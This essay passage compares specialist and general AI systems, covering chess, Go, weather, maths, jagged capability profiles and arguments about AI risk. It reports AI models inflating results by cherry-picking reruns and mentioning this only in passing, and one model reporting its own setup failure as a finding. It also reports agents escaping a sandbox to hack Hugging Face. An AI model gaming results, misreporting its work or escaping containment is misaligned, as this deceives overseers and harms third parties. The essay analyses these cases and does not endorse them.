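Chess supports Littman most clearly. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had general models play 32 games each against eight chess programs of different strengths and converted the results into ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess. They also rated the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, at 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

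| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

A rating lead of d points implies an expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leela's chess rating is 786 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which gives it an expected score of about 99% in games between them. Leela's network has only 240 million weights and plays at close to superhuman level without looking ahead, while the language models reasoned at length. A complete engine adds search, which makes it even stronger. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledges that engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading general model "without a doubt".

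General models have improved quickly, though, and models newer than those in the table may have narrowed the gap with Leela. But of the models tested for *LLM CHESS* (2025), only o3 did better than the average Chess.com player. In December 2025, no leading model reached 40% on Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 new positions that each have a single best move. The top two of five human players scored 75% on samples of about 20 puzzles.

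Language models are not held back at chess by their architecture. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model with the Llama architecture, normally used for text, that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess, compared with about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Go. In its test of move prediction, the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%, while a specialist network that imitates beginners scored 67.4%. But a language model with extra training in Go scored 88.6%, slightly more than the 87.8% of a specialist that imitates very strong amateurs, and it kept its general abilities. Its extra capacity did not prevent it from learning Go well, although matching networks that imitate people is much easier than matching a full-strength engine.

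Three games in 2026 made it clearer how far Go engines are ahead of people. Shin Jinseo, the world's best Go player, played the engine KataGo with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points, in each game. He lost the first and won the other two. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz, who writes about games, that Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves. KataGo's strength was estimating who was ahead in a position, and by how much.

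In the second game, Shin played a long, complicated opening sequence he had memorised. Morse explained that KataGo has no information about whether its opponent is human or might have studied the position, so it evaluated the sequence as a difficult fight for Shin. A little knowledge from outside Go would have helped here, contrary to Littman's third premise. The organisers had also turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games.

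### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species. Positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues to predict the position of each atom. It learned from about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories. In a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, its median accuracy was 92.4 out of 100, close to that of laboratory measurement for many proteins. General models usually help with this work by running such a program rather than predicting the coordinates themselves.

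Text is a poor format for some tasks, such as weather forecasting. GraphCast, a DeepMind network from 2023, divides the globe into about a million grid points and describes each with 227 numbers, such as temperature and wind at different heights. It uses two such descriptions, six hours apart, to predict the next, and repeats this 40 times for a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained it on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

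Each description of the weather contains about 236 million numbers. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to write out a single forecast for six hours ahead. Engineers could give it a faster output method designed for grids, but they would then be building much of a specialist weather model inside it.

### Mathematics and finance

In mathematics, general models overtook the specialists within a year. DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof had learned to write proofs that the proof checker Lean could verify, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for one problem,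 whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. They no longer needed a person to translate the questions or a separate program for geometry. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the problems were different. DeepMind had also given Gemini extra training on proofs, which made it partly a specialist.

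By October 2026 the comparison had moved beyond school contests. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). It solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9% (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). However, the problems covered a far wider range of mathematics than AlphaProof had attempted at the Olympiad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a released model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The same model can also control a robot arm and play *Grand Theft Auto*.

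In finance, a specialist model has lost to a general model built with more resources. Bloomberg built BloombergGPT in 2023, with 50 billion weights, and trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tests. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* by Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's models. On questions that require calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT scored about 43%, while GPT-4, which had no training specifically for finance, scored about 76%.

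Specialised data evidently helped when the models were roughly equal, as Littman's second premise requires. OpenAI had spent far more on training GPT-4, so it was not an equal competitor, though that would hardly matter to a bank choosing between GPT-4 and the specialised model.

### What separates the two groups

Unlimited practice against exact rules helped specialists in chess and Go, but it does not explain the whole pattern:

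| Field | Exact rules or checking? | Main training data | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Games of self-play | Specialists |
| Protein structure | No | Sequences and measured structures | Specialists |
| Weather | No | Measurements on a grid | Specialists |
| Mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs | Text and checked solutions | General models |
| Financial documents | No | Text | General models |

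The kind of data better explains where specialist systems still win. General models lead where people have written down much of the relevant knowledge and reasoning. Few people have written about the pressure at a million grid points, and even a grandmaster cannot put into words everything Leela's weights store about a position.

Specialist systems seem to keep their lead where data is both unlike text and plentiful. A weather model has decades of global records to learn from, and a chess engine can generate as many games as it needs. Robotics data, such as camera images and joint movements, is also unlike text, but specialist robot models have had relatively little of it, and general language models now top Playground's robot index. This pattern is based on a handful of cases, and it could change if developers trained general models on much more data unlike text.

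Littman's case for removing overhead is stronger for speed and cost than for accuracy. A network does roughly two calculations per weight for each token. Leela's network reads a board as 64 tokens, one per square, so judging a position takes about

2 × 240 million × 64 ≈ 31 billion calculations

A general model with 100 billion weights that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it moves would need about 2,000 trillion calculations per move, some 65,000 times as many as the specialist. Even if both found the same move, the specialist would be the sensible choice for analysing a million games.

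### Borrowing a chess engine

A general model can play chess as well as Stockfish by writing down the position in standard notation, running Stockfish, and copying the move it returns. Somebody who only wants a good move has no reason to care whether the model or Stockfish found it.

A language model that gets its moves from a chess engine has not become a better player itself. A short script could copy the moves just as well, and without the engine the model plays at its previous level. Chess organisers apply the same distinction to people, and treat consulting Stockfish during a game as cheating. The combined system has the engine's skill, while the language model contributes the separate abilities to recognise that a question is about chess, choose a suitable tool and use the answer.

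Queen, built by Bhaskar and colleagues, makes the boundary between specialist and general systems less clear. They connected Leela's network to a small language model, using new layers modelled on Flamingo's, so that the language model could read Leela's internal calculations instead of its chosen move. They trained the connecting layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. Then, over seven rounds, they had the system analyse the positions after its own candidate moves, combined the analyses into one explanation, and trained it on the result, using Stockfish to filter out mistakes. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

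Novaknown's headline misleadingly puts the language model at 514 without the engine. Bhaskar and colleagues compared versions from the start of the process, when the full system was rated 1782, and did not remove Leela from the finished Queen. A version trained without Leela scored 514, but so did a version that had Leela and skipped the questions about the board, so Leela's knowledge did not help the language model until the model had learned to read it.

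Queen also did not always repeat Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from Leela in 538. This is modest evidence of independence, because small differences can change the choice between nearly equal moves. Queen's explanations were weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated their use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. Some of that gap may come from the judge favouring its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen describes patterns that are not on the board.

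An ordinary tool call can give a language model a game engine's best moves, but it leaves out much of the judgement behind them. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tests this with the Go engine KataGo, using a language model with 14 billion weights to predict the moves of strong amateur players. The model predicted 39% of the moves when it received KataGo's best moves as text, and 50% when it could read KataGo's internal state.

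Borrowing a specialist also requires that somebody has already built one, unless the general model can build its own. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave general models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The models could test their programs in practice games, and those that practised most against strong opponents tended to do best. The programs by GPT-6 Astra, the overall winner, won only 7% of their games against three of the best programs written by people. An hour is very little time to write such a program, but the matches used simple two-player maps, and McPheeters considers real tournaments significantly harder.

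## Uneven ability within a single general model

A general model can outperform experts at one task and do worse than an ordinary adult at another that people find no harder. A model with this pattern has a jagged capability profile. This unevenness is stranger than general models losing to specialist programs at chess and weather forecasting, since people lose to those programs too.

A jagged model can attempt almost any task, unlike a narrow system such as AlphaGo, which could not attempt a translation. But a jagged model's success at one task is a less reliable guide to its success at another than it would be for a person. An employer can safely assume that a research mathematician can read bar charts and will remember next week what she learned this week, but neither assumption is safe for a model, however good it is at mathematics.

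### The trial with consultants

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), a trial of GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 small tasks to develop and market a new product. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interviews.

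*Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that on the product tasks, consultants using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Dell’Acqua and colleagues called this a jagged frontier because AI could help with one task and hurt performance on another that belonged to the same piece of work and seemed about equally difficult.

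The researchers had designed the business case to be one that GPT-4 would fail, so the trial showed that such tasks existed but not how common they were. It also measured the performance of people using the model rather than that of the model alone.

### Mathematics and paid work in 2026

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

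Scores for paid work are much lower. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test made of whole projects from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with that of a professional who was paid to do the same project, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, though the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also had better software around them. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name.

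These percentages are on different scales. On the freelance projects, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win only half the comparisons, assuming the judges never called a tie. So 41.3% is probably closer to professional standard than it looks, but 94% on FrontierMath is still far more impressive by human standards.

Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

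### Two research tasks

Fable 5's results in AI research show how uneven one model can be within a single field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch measured how much their methods improved on a strong existing one, and compared this with the improvement from a method people had recently invented. Neither model had seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

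On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and Epoch lowered the figure to 15% to account for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will, on average, make the method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report.

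GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and was probably trained on the human paper, scored highest by rebuilding part of the paper's method. It still fell short of the original, so the idea was hard to implement as well as to think of.

The AI company Prime Intellect set Fable 5 a different research task, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, the human record was 2,600, and Fable 5 got down to 2,726. It therefore closed

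(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Software could score both tasks, so a lack of feedback does not explain the difference. But Fable 5 could make good progress on Prime Intellect's task by combining and adjusting known techniques, and none of the models tested there produced a fundamentally new one.

### A score for the whole profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure a model's whole range of abilities. It defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

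| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower than educated people but far smarter at some tasks. More capable models have since replaced GPT-5, so its total score is out of date.

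The equal weights are a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although the psychological theory was not written with AI in mind, adapting and weighting the tests involved discretion. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

Adding up points also hides unevenness, because a model with 5.7 points in every ability would get the same total as GPT-5. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, but a single zero then reduces the result to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) is a reply to the original proposal. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article puts GPT-5 at about 24% when the scoring penalises unevenness. The size of the penalty should depend on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example,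 a model that stores no memories can still read its own notes.

### Why the profile is uneven

Uneven training is one likely cause. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) treat training as a limited amount of change to the weights, divided among abilities. They prove that, in their mathematical model, devoting most of that change to some abilities leads to uneven gains, unless the abilities share enough structure for one to help another. The proof doesn't establish how much structure real abilities share, which matters most here. Training on mathematics, for instance, also helps with programming contests.

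Easy checking also distorts measurements of a model's ability, because researchers can readily build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade. Published scores therefore come disproportionately from the areas where the model is strongest.

Missing long-term memory is another proposed cause. It should hurt most in jobs where people get better by learning how one company works. It explains the freelance scores less well, because human freelancers, like the model, often start with a new client and a written brief.

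Weak perception could matter more there, since many of the projects involve graphics, video or 3D design. Anthropic's table includes a chart-reading test alongside the freelance projects:

| Model | Reading charts | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 41.3% |

Fable improved sharply between versions at both reading charts and completing projects. But GPT-6 Astra read charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 and succeeded at only half as many projects, so reading charts well is not enough by itself to succeed at the projects.

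Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' trial, thinks the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but identified none of them itself. Taste is hard for a program to check, so these failures fit the training explanation better than the memory or vision explanations.

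### A common ability across tests

If skill at each task were a separate acquisition, a model's rank on one test would reveal little about its rank on another. In fact it reveals a lot. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied to language models a method that psychologists use to study general intelligence in people. The method, principal component analysis, finds the one weighted total of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, this total accounts for a share of

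(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores. If they correlate at 0.875, it explains 90%. Krakauer found 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Earlier work reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average between-test correlations of 0.56 and 0.73, and one of those studies identified three separate factors.

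These results compare models with one another, so they are compatible with jagged profiles. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on mathematics problems and 30%, 20% and 10% on office work. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model scores 60 points lower on office work.

The common factor may also exist simply because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as ten-year-olds do better than five-year-olds on any school test, even when the tests have little in common. Companies also train on overlapping data and aim at the same benchmarks. Krakauer found that the share fell to 64% once models trained to reason appeared, though that figure is based on only four models.

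Exceptions to the common ranking are easy to find. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

### Milder narrowness or a rising floor

A sceptic from 2016 might see jaggedness as a milder form of the old narrowness. On this view, models are strong where developers have concentrated their training, and the gap between Fable 5's two research results is roughly as expected. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) offers some support. It counts the ideas that models produce in response to scientific prompts and finds that much of the stronger models' higher average comes from bursts of ideas on a minority of prompts. An average can therefore rise without much improvement on the prompts where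 a model does worst.

However, many of the weak abilities are improving quickly, and in real work they may matter more than the strong ones. Suppose a project needs ten abilities and a failure in any one ruins it. A model that is 99% reliable at nine of them and 40% reliable at the tenth completes 37% of projects (0.99⁹ × 0.4). Perfecting the nine strong abilities raises this only to 40%, but raising the weak one to 80% brings it to 73%. This may be why freelance scores stayed so low while mathematics scores rose sharply, and why freelance scores then more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

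Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on every test for which it gives both scores, including robotics (64.9% against 27.6%) and business workflows (51.4% against 31.4%). Anthropic chose the tests and could have trained for some of them, but outsiders have also seen models improve at tasks they used to do badly. Models now do well on ARC-AGI puzzles that they couldn't solve in 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

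The rising floor is the better description of 2026, since a model with only a milder form of narrowness should not have improved on so many unlike tasks at once. But models still don't retain new skills in their weights after release, and the two that tried to invent a training method without knowing the answer failed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated Epoch's staff test with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

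A model can be useful well before it meets that standard, if a person handles what it does badly. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. He doubted it could run the business alone, but thought he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week.

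## What narrowness was taken to show about AI risk

Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might one day threaten humanity. Many AI researchers replied that machines able to do only one thing gave no reason to worry, which made the narrowness of AlphaGo and similar systems a public issue. This reply is step 5 of the narrowness argument, and it needs premises that are not in steps 1 to 4.

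### The case for calm in 2015 and 2016

Rodney Brooks wrote in 2015 that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded" and rested on "category errors in fungibility of capabilities". Something is fungible if one unit can replace another, as with money. Brooks meant that people were treating skill at chess or image labelling as if it could be exchanged for any other skill. He compared them to someone who sees car engines becoming more efficient and concludes that warp drives are coming soon.

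In a 2016 submission for the AAAI, which MIRI reproduced, Stephen Smith reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Smith argued that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold back research, but also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

The National Science and Technology Council advised the White House that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". Its reasoning was more careful than Brooks's. It wrote that in the near to medium term the government should take almost exactly the same steps whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones. This could be good advice even if general AI were fairly close, as long as those steps also prepared for it.

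These arguments rely, in different mixtures, on three unstated premises:

- General AI would arrive slowly, and people would see it coming.
- Serious preparation could wait until they did.
- Only general systems are dangerous.

### Slow and visible?

In 2016, less than four years before GPT-3 appeared, Barack Obama came close to stating the first premise outright. He told Wired that if general AI came into view over three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and figure it out.

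In 2020 Oren Etzioni made the premise testable by naming warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary, lists them as programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".

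One of the warning signs he called canaries, AI solving Winograd schemas, had almost appeared by the time he named it. Later that year, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 88.6% on a standard set of these schemas and that the best earlier system had scored 90.1%. Self-driving cars, another of the signs, took much longer. Brooks points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that in mid-2026 Waymo's taxis still had remote staff who could tell a car to ignore a traffic light that had lost power. Language models were writing large programs by then, so anyone waiting for all the warning signs would have waited too long.

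Progress was visible because companies published their results, but people disagreed about what those results showed. Etzioni saw GPT-3 as a repeat of the misplaced excitement of the 1950s.

"Slowly" is harder to judge. The Council suggested that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level, and so far there has been no overnight leap. But many small steps can still happen within a few years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two forecasters about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil estimated around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo above 50%. The Council's cover letter had called even human-level general AI "very unlikely" before October 2036. Few people would now call its arrival by then very unlikely, but the Council's forecast could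 still come true, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Could preparation wait?

Let W be the time between a warning that people accept and the arrival of dangerous AI, and let L be the time needed to prepare. Waiting for the warning is safe only if

W ≥ L

AlphaGo's narrowness was evidence about how far away general AI was, which is different from how long preparation would take or how much warning there would be. Suppose general AI is 30 years away, preparation takes 15 years, and the warning people accept comes five years before general AI arrives. Someone who waits for that warning will start ten years too late, even though "decades away" was correct.

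Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows found that most expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied by asking whether we should ignore catastrophic risks simply because most experts think they are more than 25 years away. It noted that the same poll could have carried the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

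Ten years later the preparation is unfinished. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make such a system reliably do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus (2026) quotes Hubinger in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and rejects the forecast, but agrees that no safety work sponsored by people who fear extinction has led to a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

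The problems that Nick Bostrom's institute listed for the White House in 2016 did not depend on a system's design. They included how to supervise a system when feedback is sparse, how to stop it from resisting interruption, and how to keep it from taking its objective too literally. Research on these problems did not have to wait until people knew that the leading systems would be language models, although some early research was probably wasted.

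The Council's claim that both sides should want the same policies is also less convincing now. It still fits the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because better ordinary security might have prevented that. But according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Dario Amodei proposed in September that laboratories and countries cooperate on pacing the most advanced AI and bring in more outside observers. A government worried only about privacy and biased software would have little reason to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

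### Dangers that do not require generality

The sceptics of 2016 accepted that narrow systems could be dangerous. Smith warned that high-speed trading programs made decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people could monitor, and suggested that governments might limit their speed and scale. Etzioni told Scientific American that a loan program could discriminate by race without using race as a variable, because postcodes can stand in for it. On the Seattle radio station KUOW, he and the physicist Max Tegmark agreed that weaponised AI could be devastating, especially in the hands of dictators.

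Narrow systems can also be misused. A program that only recognizes faces can help a government track its critics, and a tool that helps chemists avoid harmful molecules could help someone find them.

AlphaGo could not deceive its operators or break out of its computer, because its only outputs were Go moves. Its narrowness was a sound reason not to worry about those dangers, but only as long as AI systems stayed similarly narrow.

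But a system can become dangerous well before it meets the Council's definition of general AI. The agents that hacked Hugging Face needed to be good at computer security, but they didn't need unrelated skills such as making an omelette, Etzioni's example.

### Where the sceptics stand in 2026

Brooks has changed his view least. He still expects no AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot with any real idea of its own existence before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits he had no idea that the next big thing in AI would be language models. He stresses the danger that they produce things that merely sound like answers, so developers will have to keep them "boxed in". His mouse and dog comparisons may turn out to be right, but they are little help in judging risk, since a program can break into a computer without any idea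 of its own existence.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs, comes closest to the old argument. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces existing human knowledge. He also relied on the premise of slow arrival, arguing that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over.

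Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the Hugging Face hack. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes. But in 2016 Andrew Critch of MIRI warned the White House that powerful systems might find clever ways around people's constraints. His worry did not require the machine to rebel, and a system that pursues an assigned goal through a gap in its restraints is roughly what he described.

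From the start, Etzioni had another reason for calm, one that didn't depend on AI being narrow. In an essay excerpted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", and pointed out that a calculator does not start making its own calculations. The argument was better in 2014 than it is today, because developers now deliberately build agents that work for hours without supervision.

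Etzioni's views on policy have shifted further. In 2016 he thought it was a very good idea for the leading technology companies to work together on ethical standards. Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* that in October 2026 he and Tegmark disagreed over whether OpenAI's sandbox breakout was rogue AI or human error, but that neither trusted companies to police themselves and both wanted to give an AI system no more access than its work requires.

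Gary Marcus now rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 because he thinks nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. His objection doesn't depend on AI being narrow, and he thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually. He worries more about present harms and about the power AI companies are gathering, which he thinks talk of doom has helped them gain.

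His demand for a detailed story is partly fair. People could predict that AlphaGo would beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves, so the lack of a detailed story does not prove that there is no danger. But they based that prediction on a record of games, and nobody has a comparable record of wars between people and machines.

### Drexler's services

Other researchers have treated narrowness as a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources.

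The collection becomes general because some of its services develop new ones. Given an unfamiliar task, some tools would specify it and collect data, others would train a model, and others would test the result. AI research could speed up in the same way, with people still choosing what to build. This process doesn't require a single system with long-term goals of its own.

Drexler separated broad knowledge from broad aims, and pointed out that even translation needs wide knowledge of the world. Language models therefore don't necessarily refute his view, even though one set of weights now does the work of many services. A general model that answers one request and stops is quite close to what he had in mind, unlike an agent that works for days towards an open-ended goal. But nothing in the technology stops a developer from turning the model into such an agent.

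### Tools instead of general agents

Drexler was mainly describing what he thought could happen, whereas Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to enforce something like it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaGo was highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow. Aguirre would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties and stop developers from building systems with all three.

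He proposes strict legal liability for the full combination and lighter rules for narrow or passive tools. He also proposes limiting computation to about 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run one. The training limit is roughly 3,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3, which was about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Such a limit is relatively easy to check, but it measures a model's size rather than its breadth. It would block an enormous but harmless weather model and allow a general agent trained efficiently enough to stay under the limit. This is presumably why Aguirre doesn't rely on it alone.

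### The cost of staying narrow

The main objection is economic. Suppose a general model costs F to train and a further a to adapt to each task, while a separate specialist costs s per task. For n tasks, the general model is cheaper when

n > F / (s − a)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to build and $20,000 to adapt to each task, while a specialist system costs $2 million per task. The general model is then cheaper overall for more than about 505 tasks, and an economy has many thousands. The buyer also avoids collecting data for every small job, which was the main burden in the 2010s.

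Gwern Branwen added a reason to expect agents in particular. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argued that a system that acts for itself will beat one that only advises, because people slow down the advisory system and because an agent can choose the actions and data from which it learns most. Companies that held back from using agents would then lose to competitors that used them.

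One decent reply is that training cost matters less for a task that runs billions of times, because a small specialist model is far cheaper to run. Another is that customers pay for reliability. Brooks expects usable products to come from the companies that can control their language models, and he cites coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field. On this view, the market rewards restraint, at least where mistakes are expensive for the buyer.

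Unlike AlphaGo, a restricted general model still has other abilities in its weights, and someone who removes the restrictions may get them back. Training a model that never had those abilities works well for proteins or weather but is much harder for office work, where a useful assistant has to understand almost any request.

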